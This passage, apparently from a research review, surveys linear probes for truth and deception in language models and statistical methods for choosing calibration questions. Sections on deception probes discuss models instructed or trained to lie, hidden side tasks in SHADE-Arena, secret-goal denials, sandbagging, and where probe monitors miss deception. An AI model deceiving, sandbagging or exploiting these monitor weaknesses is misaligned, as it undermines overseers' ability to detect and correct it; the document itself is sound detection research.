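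A general notion of truth also might not appear as a single direction, since a model could represent truth in a way that no linear probe can read. In Liu and colleagues' tests on new kinds of task, fine-tuning the whole model gave 77.7% accuracy, compared with about 70% for the probes. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the difference doesn't show that the original model already contained the extra information.

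Rejecting the argument doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Suppose that true statements in dataset A lie at $(1, 0, 0)$ and false ones at $(-1, 0, 0)$, while in dataset B true statements lie at $(0, 1, 0)$ and false ones at $(0, -1, 0)$. A probe fitted on A has an AUROC of 0.5 on B. A probe fitted on both finds the weights $(1, 1, 0)$ and classifies everything correctly, even though truth lies along a different axis in each dataset. On a dataset C that uses the third axis, its AUROC would again be 0.5.

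A combined probe can therefore succeed even if the model has entirely separate notions of truth for different tasks. Liu and colleagues ran a stricter test, fitting probes on a varied set of tasks that excluded the target task. Their probes recovered about two-thirds of the performance above chance, which suggests that the tasks share a good deal but not everything.

Ying and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by removing information from the activations. After they erased everything that let a linear probe detect one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still worked on their own datasets, but some no longer transferred to other datasets. Which transfers failed depended on what had been erased. A model they fitted to these results assigned most of the information to directions shared by three to six of the datasets, and little to directions shared by all of them or used by only one.

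They argue from this that failed transfer isn't simply due to a lack of varied fitting data. If they are right, adding more kinds of statement helps with a new kind only when the added kinds share directions with it. Ying and colleagues recommend fitting probes on the most varied data possible, but warn that the probes may still miss new kinds of deception. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a related problem, that activation probes do much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

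#### Whether the model uses the direction

Even a probe that transfers to every set of questions might not reveal what the model believes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) argues that a probe's scores must also be coherent. A probe that rates both a statement and its negation as true hasn't found a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann show that coherence isn't enough, because a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" can be as coherent as one that tracks "true". They add a requirement from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that the model must use the information for its own task.

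Ying and colleagues tested this by adding truth directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one dataset increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07, which lowers those odds by about 7%.

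So the directions that transferred least steered the model better. Ying and colleagues offer one explanation: the general direction is a sum of specific ones, as in the example with three axes, and the model uses only the specific ones. But the effects are small, and the test favoured directions fitted on factual statements. The general direction also includes whatever distinguishes sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to those lies did even more harm than the general one.

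Marks and Tegmark had found much larger effects on a different task. They fitted a difference-of-means direction on affirmative and negated statements about cities, then added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while the model judged false statements about Spanish words. This moved the model's verdict 85% of the way from its usual response for false statements to its usual response for true ones. A direction fitted by logistic regression on the same city statements moved it only 33% of the way, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label statements as true or false, whereas Ying and colleagues measured which name or date it would give as an answer. A model may use a fairly general truth direction when it judges statements but rely on something more specific when it recalls a fact.

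## Deception probes fitted on varied prompts, styles and scenarios

A deception probe predicts whether a model is misleading the person it is talking to. Models rarely do this without a reason, so researchers usually create examples by instructing a model to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others. The probe can then learn any difference between the two sets. Several studies from 2026 tested how much it helps to vary the prompts, the writing style or the scenarios.

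### Pairs that differ only in the instruction

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on a widely used method for fitting deception probes, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher takes a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and inserts it into two chats as the model's reply. The system prompt (the instructions that precede the conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one chat and a deceptive person in the other. The probe is a logistic regression that uses the model's activations on the reply to predict which system prompt the chat had.

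Both replies contain the same words, so the wording can't reveal the label. The researcher also drops the last five tokens of each reply. A reply cut off at "The blue whale is the" isn't yet true or false, so the probe can't classify it by its truth. It has to rely on how the instruction changes the model's activations, a change that Natarajan and colleagues interpret as an intention to deceive. But the model didn't write the replies, so the fitting set contains no lies that the model chose to tell.

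### A threshold set on ordinary chats

To use the probe as a monitor, we need a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. One way to set the threshold without deceptive examples is to run the probe on ordinary chats and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 chats, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so the false-alarm rate on similar chats could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

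A larger error arises if the ordinary chats used to set the threshold don't represent the ones the probe will monitor. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold using only factual chats, so that the probe flags 1% of them, but at that threshold it also flags 20% of requests for fiction. If a tenth of the monitored chats are requests for fiction, the false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the false alarms come from those requests.

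These numbers are invented, but Natarajan and colleagues did find that the probe fitted on the default prompts flagged many harmless examples of fiction. They also cite a 2024 investigation, which concluded that similar classifiers mostly separated the recall of facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Adding fiction to the ordinary chats would correct the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, but the probe would then miss more lies. To improve the ranking, the researcher has to add honest fiction to the fitting set.

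The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per episode. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) scores every step that an AI agent takes. On one of its benchmarks, Qwen3.5-397B took about 31 steps in an average honest episode. If each harmless step independently had a 1% chance of raising an alarm, 27% of these episodes would contain at least one false alarm. On a second benchmark, with about 78 steps per honest episode, 54% would. Alarms probably cluster in certain episodes, so the true shares should be lower.

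Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the harmless steps of the same scenarios they used to measure detection. The false-positive rate is therefore 1% by construction in those scenarios, and it could be quite different in new ones. Even if it stayed at 1%, most alarms could be false when deception is rare, as the base-rate calculation in the section on statistics showed.

### Changing the instructions or the facts

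Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of instruction pair, dataset of facts, layer and tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Dataset of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
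| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On Gemma, the choice of instruction pair explained 28 times as much of the variance in AUROC as the choice of fact dataset, so its typical effect was about five times as large.

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They wrote 57 new instruction pairs, of which 16 targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, 34 rephrased the contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven were controls about harmless behaviour, such as joking. If the analysis included the controls, they probably increased the share due to instructions, because a probe fitted on jokes is unlikely to detect lies. The 12 datasets of facts were much more alike, each containing about 200 short statements. The result shows that the subject of the statements matters little, but replacing them with dialogues might still matter.

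On ten test datasets, the default instruction pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The single pair that did best on a small validation set reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the targeted pairs separately for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure partly reflects luck, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each pair using its results on the same dataset.

Two checks suggest that the specialisation is partly real. First, the best pair on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. Second, on test sets generated for each of the 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for half of the sets and beat the default in 12 of the 16.

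Even after the instructions were changed, the probes did much worse than probes fitted on the test datasets themselves, which had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on held-out examples in nine of the ten datasets. Some of that advantage may come from shortcuts specific to each dataset, so those scores aren't necessarily a realistic target for a probe that has to work on other datasets.

The default probe did worst on questions from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie about facts they know. Its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about software problems with the 737 MAX. The default probe flags the model's truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to replies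 that don't fit the role, much like the combined probe of Ying and colleagues in the previous section. A probe fitted with instructions about lying under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697 on these questions.

### Adding writing styles

A fitting set can also have too narrow a range of writing styles in its replies. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, instructed four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to answer 1,000 factual questions honestly and then falsely. The models wrote their own answers, unlike in the previous recipe. Probes on the last token had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out answers in the same plain style.

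Kumar then tested the probes on answers in eight other styles, including Shakespearean, formal and sarcastic. The average AUROC was 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. Kumar argues that the probes learned superficial differences between honest and deceptive answers from the plain fitting set, and that larger models remove these differences by following style instructions more faithfully.

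Kumar added examples in four of the eight styles to the fitting set, then tested new probes on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest model.

The added styles account for only a small part of the largest model's increase in AUROC from 0.485 to 0.983. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe fitted only on plain answers already had an AUROC of 0.921 on the same four styles. Adding the styled examples raised this by 0.062, similar to the smaller model's gain of 0.063. Nearly all of the largest model's gain was on Shakespearean and sarcastic answers, because the plain probe was already at 0.989 or better on the other two styles. The new fitting set was also larger, so some of the improvement could be due to the extra examples rather than their variety.

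Kumar's results also raise the possibility, which Kumar acknowledges, that the probes detect the instruction to lie instead of the deception. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probes separated these examples from honest answers as well as they separated real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in both cases.

A baseline given only the words of the answers supports the same conclusion. Its AUROC was about 0.55 for the two smaller models and just under 0.5 for the two larger ones. It should have scored higher if the shortcut were a difference in vocabulary. The probes read activations that the system prompt has already influenced, so the prompt is a more likely source of the signal. Such a probe could still detect that a model has been told to deceive, but it might miss a model that deceives without being told to.

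The probe fitted on instructed lies transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. On examples from MASK, its AUROC was 0.147 for the largest model and about 0.22 for the two smallest. It did better than chance only on the 12-billion-parameter model, at 0.753. Like Natarajan and colleagues' result, this suggests that an explicit instruction to lie and pressure to lie in a role can affect activations in opposite ways. Adding styles to examples of instructed lies gives the probe no information about lies told under pressure in a role.

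### Keeping only some directions

Another approach keeps the same fitting examples but limits which parts of the activations the probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) fitted probes on Llama-3.1-8B in scenarios where the model played a deceptive or honest role. It tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and on two tasks about concealing insider trading, one where the model writes a report to its manager and one where it answers a question about what it did.

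They first applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the activations and sorts them by how much the fitting examples vary along each one. They kept the first 100 components and searched for a small subset that worked on the new task. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from that task. They always fitted the probe's weights on the original scenarios, and they tested it on examples from the new task that they hadn't used in the search.

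| Components used | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The fitting set therefore contained enough information for much better transfer, but ordinary logistic regression gave too much weight to directions that didn't transfer. Choosing the components with the largest variance did much worse than the search on both of these tasks. The third task, answering a question about insider trading, was already fairly easy: a probe using all activations scored 0.874.

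The search isn't practical on its own because it needs labelled target examples. To avoid needing them, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring fitting examples for each component. The language model described the difference and rated how well it would generalise. Keeping only the 19 components that got the top rating twice closed 78% of the gap to the search on the insider trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging.

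Selecting components can't replace varied data if two features always occur together. In the negation example from the section on statistics, all the activations lay on a single line. The one principal component along that line combined truth with negation, so no choice of components could have separated them. Yoo and Skapars' evidence also comes from one model and one fitting dataset.

### 163,016 transcripts in 28 families

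Hollinsworth and colleagues instead built a much larger fitting set, FIBS, with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in subject or format. They label each transcript by whether the model's last reply contains a statement the model believes is false, which avoids the question of intent. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript, so a researcher can label them without studying the particular model.

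Nineteen families, which contain 76% of the transcripts, add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing dataset. The first answer can be honest or deceptive, and the second is a lie if it is "No" after an honest answer or "Yes" after a deceptive one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the honesty of the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own, so the probe has to detect whether the second answer accurately describes the first.

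Five more families contain replies that models wrote themselves, for example when playing games that reward deception or when pressured to lie. The other four cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports a tool's output. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced the labels exactly, controlled for transcript length and number of messages, and allowed at most 8,000 transcripts per family. A strong language model's judgements suggest that about 0.7% of the labels are wrong. Most of the scenarios are artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include the model's reasoning.

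#### Detecting hidden tasks and false denials

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent does an ordinary task and, in half the episodes, also has a hidden task the user didn't request. After each step, they asked the agent "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and entered the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn. The score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers, which cancels anything that affects both equally.

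The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest language model that monitored only the agent's visible actions. The four types of probe tested ranged from averages of linear probes at six layers to a small neural network that reads many tokens and layers together. On Qwen3.5-397B, their AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. Yet at a 1% false-alarm rate, one type flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the hidden task onwards, while another flagged only 22%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide large differences at the strict thresholds a monitor needs.

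The researchers also tested models that had been trained to have a secret goal and deny it. A reader can't tell from the transcript whether such a denial is false. The probes separated false denials from honest ones with a median AUROC of 0.908 across eight models. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of them, but only 0.63 for a model trained to underperform in maths. A simpler score, based on how likely the model was to admit that it had answered untruthfully, had a median of 0.913. The probes fitted on the varied set therefore transferred to these lies, but they weren't clearly better than asking the model whether it had lied.

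#### More rows or more families

Detection on SHADE-Arena improved as the fitting set grew from 3,000 transcripts to the full 152,980 that remained after the researchers held some out. Even the last increase, from 39,000, raised the average AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and probe type, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of them. On Qwen3.5-397B, the gains were between 0.003 and 0.010.

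These experiments used every family at every size. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-397B, Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed the number of transcripts and varied the number of families. The number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015 at 15,000 transcripts and 0.005 at 39,000. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a clear gain from more families. Fifteen of these were at 6,000 transcripts, including nine gains over a single family. At 3,000 transcripts, the results varied too much to tell whether more families helped.

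This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues, who found that variety mattered much more than the number of examples. One reason is that the studies compared different amounts of variety. Liu and colleagues went from one dataset to 41, while the FIBS comparison at 39,000 transcripts was only between 14 and 28 families. No single FIBS family is large enough to supply even 15,000 transcripts. If the first few families provide most of the benefit, both results could be right. The gains over a single family at 6,000 transcripts fit this explanation.

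Many of the families also share a format. Of the 28, 19 use an added question, so a random choice of three includes at least one of these 97% of the time, and any choice of 14 includes at least five. The SHADE-Arena test also ends with a question about the agent's own behaviour, so even the smaller selections were likely to contain the most relevant format. Adding families therefore mostly changed the subject. Natarajan and colleagues also found that changing the subject had little effect. By contrast, changing their instruction pair altered what distinguished honest examples from deceptive ones.

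The type of probe may explain why extra transcripts helped. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which gained little from extra examples. In the FIBS study, the last increase in data on Qwen3.5-397B produced a gain of 0.010 for a small neural network with about 7 million parameters and 0.003 for a linear probe with about 25,000. The neural network didn't gain more than the linear probe on every model, so the type of probe is only a partial explanation.

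A gain of 0.005 can also matter more than it appears to. If AUROC is already 0.98, the gain removes a quarter of the remaining error and could considerably change detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. A better test of variety would leave out all the families with an added question, or test on a kind of deception that most of the families don't resemble. Ying and colleagues' probes failed on that kind of shift.

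### Probes in production

Google has reported using probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, rather than deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the data used to develop these probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmful requests can closely resemble ordinary questions about defending a computer system, so the fitting set included harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks.

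| Prompts | Fitting | Choosing the threshold | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless but similar to attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless, long, from random traffic | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks, short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks in long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Attempts to get past safeguards | No | No | Yes |

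The harmless short prompts included real user traffic with personal details removed. The three sets shared no prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. The test prompts came from different distributions than the other two sets, so the results are a more direct measure of how well the thresholds transfer than results from thresholds set on the test cases would be.

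Long prompts were a particular problem because a standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful passage can have little effect on the score of a long document. If 50 harmful tokens score 8 and 9,950 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.96, which looks harmless. Fitting on long prompts would have addressed this, but it increased training costs more than tenfold. Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that use the highest token score, or the highest average within a short window. These handled long prompts better even though the fitting set contained none.

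The researchers conclude that broad generalisation needed both the right type of probe and a diverse fitting set, and that neither solved the problem of attackers who adapt to the safeguards.

They also combined the probe with a language model that reads the prompt. The probe's score is used alone when it is very high or very low, and only the prompts in between go to the language model, which saves compute. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. A harmful prompt with a very low probe score never reaches the language model, so the language model can't correct the probe's confident errors.

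## Methods for choosing questions, and trials of them

Labels are expensive when only an expert can judge an answer, so a researcher has to choose which answers are most useful to label. Labeling only the answers a model is unsure of will miss its confident errors, as does a second check on middling scores.

### Random samples and equal numbers per band

Suppose a probe has scored 10,000 of a model's answers to the target questions, with 8,000 scoring high, 1,500 in the middle and 500 low. The researcher can label 200 of these answers.

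The simplest method is to draw the 200 at random, which gives about 160 high, 30 middle and 10 low scores. Another is to label roughly equal numbers from each band. The table compares the two methods, using accuracies that the researcher wouldn't know in advance. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ answers is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$.

| Band | Accuracy | Labels, random | Standard error | Labels, equal | Standard error |
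|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.95 | 160 | 0.017 | 67 | 0.027 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 30 | 0.09 | 67 | 0.06 |
| Low | 0.20 | 10 | 0.13 | 66 | 0.05 |

Equal allocation makes the estimate for the low band much more precise and the one for the high band less precise. It also distorts the overall average. Only 58.5% of the 200 labelled answers would be right, although the model's true accuracy is 86%. The researcher can correct this by weighting each band by its share of all the answers:

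$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.86.$$

Equal allocation isn't worth the extra work if the only goal is to estimate overall accuracy. Its weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.023, compared with 0.025 for a simple random sample and 0.020 for a sample with exactly 160, 30 and 10 answers from the three bands. Equal allocation is useful for fitting a calibrator, which needs reasonable estimates at every score.

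Equal allocation is also worse than random sampling at finding confident errors. The high band contains 400 wrong answers, of which a random sample would include about eight and equal allocation only about three. A researcher mainly worried about confident errors should therefore label more high-scoring answers than equal allocation provides.

Selecting answers by score distorts a calibrator less than it distorts an average. The answers within each narrow range of scores are still a random sample, so the share of right answers at a given score doesn't change. Isotonic regression can follow these shares closely. Platt scaling has to fit one smooth curve to all the bands, and without weights it may fit the low band better than the high band, which contains most of the answers.

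### Oversampling errors

Selecting answers by whether they are wrong changes the share of right answers at every score. It can still be useful when the model is usually right, because a small random calibration set would then contain few errors. The researcher must already know which answers are wrong, so the method suits questions that have an answer key.

Suppose all 10,000 answers in the example have labels, and the researcher keeps 100 of the 8,600 right answers and 100 of the 1,400 wrong ones. The sample would contain about 29 high-scoring errors, compared with eight in a random sample of the same size, but only about 88 high-scoring right answers. Accuracy would therefore appear to be 0.76 instead of 0.95 in the high band, and 0.20 instead of 0.60 in the middle band. A calibrator fitted on this sample would be badly underconfident on the target questions.

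Counting each right answer 86 times and each wrong one 14 times restores the original accuracies. This requires knowing what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers the sample includes. Someone who collects striking failures without recording how many answers they searched can use them to study what goes wrong, but not to fit probabilities.

### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling labels the answers whose scores are closest to 0.5, so all 200 labels in the example would go to the middle band. The measured accuracy would be about 0.60, and the researcher would learn nothing about the 8,000 high-scoring answers. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues warn in *Active Testing* (2021) that choosing the least certain cases tends to make a model look worse than it is, especially an overconfident one.

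Uncertainty sampling comes from active learning, which chooses examples to label in order to improve a model rather than to measure it. Cases near a classifier's boundary can help show where the boundary should be, so the method makes more sense for a fitting set than for a calibration or test set. Even for a fitting set, it may select many near-copies of the same difficult question.

*Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?* (Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) combines uncertainty with variety to avoid this when choosing worked examples for a model's prompt. The method takes the half of the unlabelled examples that the model is least certain about and links each one to others with a similar meaning. It then repeatedly picks the example whose group contains the most examples not yet covered. Across nine datasets and seven models, accuracy averaged 4.4 percentage points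 higher than with the best earlier method. The result supports mixing uncertainty with variety, but a prompt with a few examples is very different from a probe fitted on activations.

*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) proposes labelling the cases with the largest estimated calibration error first, and using uncertainty only to break ties. It estimates the error by comparing a case's score with the average label of similarly scored cases. If high-scoring answers had an average score of 0.97 but only 85% of the labelled ones were right, the method would label more of them because of the 0.12 gap. This can reveal confident errors that ordinary uncertainty sampling would miss. But the estimate is only useful if the researcher already has some labels at similar scores, so it makes sense to start with a random sample.

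### Sorting questions by repeated sampling

All the methods so far rely on a score to sort the answers, and that score may be wrong. Kossen and colleagues show why this matters when measuring accuracy. Their method selects each question with a probability proportional to the chance that the model's answer is wrong, as estimated by a second model called a surrogate.

Using the original model as its own surrogate saves work, but the surrogate's predictions then always match the model's. If the model gives one answer with a confidence of 0.99 and another with 0.50, their estimated chances of error are 0.01 and 0.50, so the researcher would be 50 times less likely to check the first answer, even if it is wrong. Kossen and colleagues therefore recommend a surrogate that makes different mistakes, such as one from another model family.

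Repeated sampling is another way to sort questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use it to estimate a large model's accuracy from a few labels:

1. Ask a smaller, cheaper model each question ten times.
2. Group its answers by meaning and calculate the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, a split of seven to three gives 0.61, and a split of four, three and three gives 1.09.
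3. Put the questions with zero entropy in one band and divide the rest into four bands of equal size.
4. Label some randomly chosen questions from every band, with relatively more from the bands where the answers varied most.
5. Weight each band's result by its share of all the questions.

The fourth step approximates a classical rule, Neyman allocation, which gives band $h$ a number of labels proportional to $N_h\sigma_h$, where $N_h$ is the number of questions in the band and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the results within it. In the example with 10,000 answers, the rule would assign about 130, 55 and 15 labels to the high, middle and low bands. The standard error of the overall accuracy would be 0.019, slightly lower than the 0.020 from an allocation of 160, 30 and 10.

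The true $\sigma_h$ is unknown before labelling, so Liu and colleagues replace it with $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75$, where $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The added 0.75 ensures that the band with zero entropy still gets labels, which is important since a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. A separate model reveals such an error only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

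They tested the method on three text benchmarks and one with images, using models from the Qwen and GPT-5.4 families. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 22 labels chosen by the method gave the same precision as 30 chosen at random.

A comparison of allocation rules on one benchmark is harder to interpret. The average squared error, relative to random sampling, was 91% with equal allocation, 91% with allocation proportional to band size and 84% with Liu and colleagues' rule. But with 100 labels, their rule appeared to beat the theoretical optimum, probably because of noise. Raising the rule's added constant from 0.75 to 5 makes it almost proportional, so the error should have been close to 91%, but it was 88%. The rule's advantage over simpler ones may therefore be smaller than it looks.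 Liu and colleagues also measured only how well the method estimates accuracy, so it is still unknown whether it produces a better calibration set.

### Weights for actively chosen questions

When every question has its own chance of selection, a researcher can weight questions individually rather than by band. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. Suppose the researcher selects $M$ of $N$ questions, one at a time. For the $m$-th question selected, let $r_m$ be its chance of selection at that step divided by the average chance of all the questions that remained. Its weight is

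$$v_m = \frac{c_m}{r_m} + 1 - c_m, \qquad \text{where } c_m = \frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

If every remaining question was equally likely to be selected, $r_m = 1$ and the weight is 1. In the first of 200 selections from 10,000 questions, a question with five times the average chance of selection gets a weight of 0.22, and one with a tenth of the average chance gets 9.8. Multiplying each selected question's loss by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the model's average loss on all 10,000 questions.

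The proof requires every question to have some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the most uncertain question breaks this condition, and no weights can make up for the questions it would never choose. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing completely at random some of the time. If a fifth of the selections are random, every question has at least a fifth of the average chance, so no weight can exceed 5. Without this cap, one rarely chosen question with a huge weight can dominate the estimate.

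#### When to use weights in fitting

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the weights help when a model is trained on the selected examples. The weights helped in linear regression on a simple artificial dataset, where the line fitted without them followed the unusual points that the selection favoured. In neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, the weights made no difference or made the results slightly worse.

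They attribute this to two errors that partly cancelled out. A flexible network fits its training examples too well, so its training loss is too low. Active selection favours difficult examples, which makes the measured loss too high. Removing only the second error can make the network perform worse.

A researcher should normally weight a calibrator's questions, according to the argument in the section on statistics, but weights may do little for a linear probe with thousands of parameters. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test probes on language models. They do recommend weights for measuring a finished model, where overfitting is no longer a concern.

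#### Trials on language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used the weights to estimate the loss of Llama-2 models on text classification. Training a surrogate repeatedly would have taken a lot of compute, so they used an existing model with a few labelled examples in its prompt and no further training. With up to 400 labels, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for estimating the loss of a model ten times as large.

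The method failed on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, when the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and target. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. Both versions of the model were probably confident in the right answer to a mislabelled question, which would give that question a very small chance of selection, a large weight and a very large loss.

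Removing the 136 questions with the highest losses solved the problem. Berrada and colleagues found that 67% of these questions had wrong labels. The rest, about 45 questions, were apparently the model's own errors, made with high confidence. A researcher building a calibration set should therefore check the labels of such questions by hand, because deleting them all would also remove the confident errors the set needs.

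Liu and colleagues tried to extend this approach to models that write out their answers, but it did no better than random sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They attribute the failure to the weights on individual questions, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target model. Weighting whole bands avoids this, because each band has a minimum number of labels and all its questions have the same weight.

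### Questions on which two models disagree

Researchers can also choose calibration questions by comparing a chat model with the pretrained model it was made from. The pretrained model is often better calibrated, so they can fit a temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closer to the pretrained model's, without needing an answer key.

An earlier method fitted the temperature only on questions where the pretrained and chat models chose the same option. When they disagree, the pretrained model may give the chat model's answer a very low probability, and matching that probability can push the temperature so high that the chat model becomes underconfident. But leaving out the disagreements also leaves out many hard questions. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a median disagreement rate of 28.9% on medical exam questions and 46.7% on maths problems.

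In a test that returned a growing share of the disagreements to the calibration set, calibration error fell at first, was lowest with roughly 40% to 60% of them included, and rose again as the share approached 100%.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a chat model always gives its chosen option a logit of 6 and the other three options a logit of 0, so its confidence is 0.993. The pretrained model gives that chosen option a probability of 0.70 when the two models agree, which is 70% of the time, and 0.10 when they disagree. The fitted temperature makes the chat model's confidence equal the average of these probabilities over the calibration set.

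| Disagreements included | Fitted temperature | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.70 |
| Half | 4.1 | 0.59 |
| All | 5.1 | 0.52 |

Suppose the chat model is right on 75% of the agreements and 25% of the disagreements, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Using no disagreements makes the chat model overconfident, and using all of them makes it underconfident, because the pretrained model underestimates the answers it disagrees with. Using half of them happens to give almost the right confidence.

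The best share of disagreements to include depends on the models and the questions, and a researcher can't identify it without labels. SupportCal therefore includes every disagreement but gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. It divides the pretrained model's probability for the chat model's answer by its probability for the answer it rates most likely. If these are 0.30 and 0.40, the ratio is 0.75. SupportCal then multiplies this by the average of the same ratio across other pretrained models. If that average is 0.80, the question gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Questions on which the models agree keep a weight of 1.

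| Dataset | Chat models | Raw ECE | ECE, agreements only | ECE, SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 12 | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| Maths problems | 7 | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

The improvement over using only agreements was consistent but usually small. The median reduction in ECE was about 0.010 on the medical questions and 0.007 on maths. One model, Yi-1.5-9B, accounted for more than half of the total improvement in maths. For three of the seven models tested on maths, SupportCal did worse than another method, which averages predictions over several orders of the answer options. In one case, that method had an ECE of 0.018, compared with 0.061 for SupportCal.

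The predictions of the other pretrained models also matter. When Luo and colleagues based the weights only on the chat model's own pretrained version, the ECE for Qwen2.5-14B on maths was 0.084, worse than the 0.061 from dropping all the disagreements. Their comparison doesn't include a calibrator fitted on correct answers, so it doesn't show how much labelling even a few questions would help. The method also needs a fixed list of answer options.

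### Matched sets

Sampling methods choose among existing questions, so they can't supply combinations of properties that the pool lacks. A matched set is built to include every combination of the property the probe should detect and any suspected shortcut.

Suppose 100 right answers include 70 long and 30 short ones, and 100 wrong answers include 30 long and 70 short ones. A probe that detects only length would be 70% accurate. Keeping 30 answers of each of the four kinds reduces its accuracy to 50% but discards 80 of the 200 labels. Writing 40 more short right answers and 40 more long wrong ones also reduces it to 50% and keeps all 200 labels.

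The number of combinations grows quickly with each added shortcut. The label and three yes-or-no shortcuts give 16 combinations, so a set of 200 would have only 12 or 13 examples of each. The researcher can instead balance each shortcut separately against the label, which needs fewer examples, but a combination of shortcuts may still predict the label.

Some combinations hardly exist. Matching on dates, for example, would require questions about events after the model's training data ends that the model still answers correctly. Most of those would be easy to guess, which would introduce another shortcut, so using only questions about earlier events is safer.

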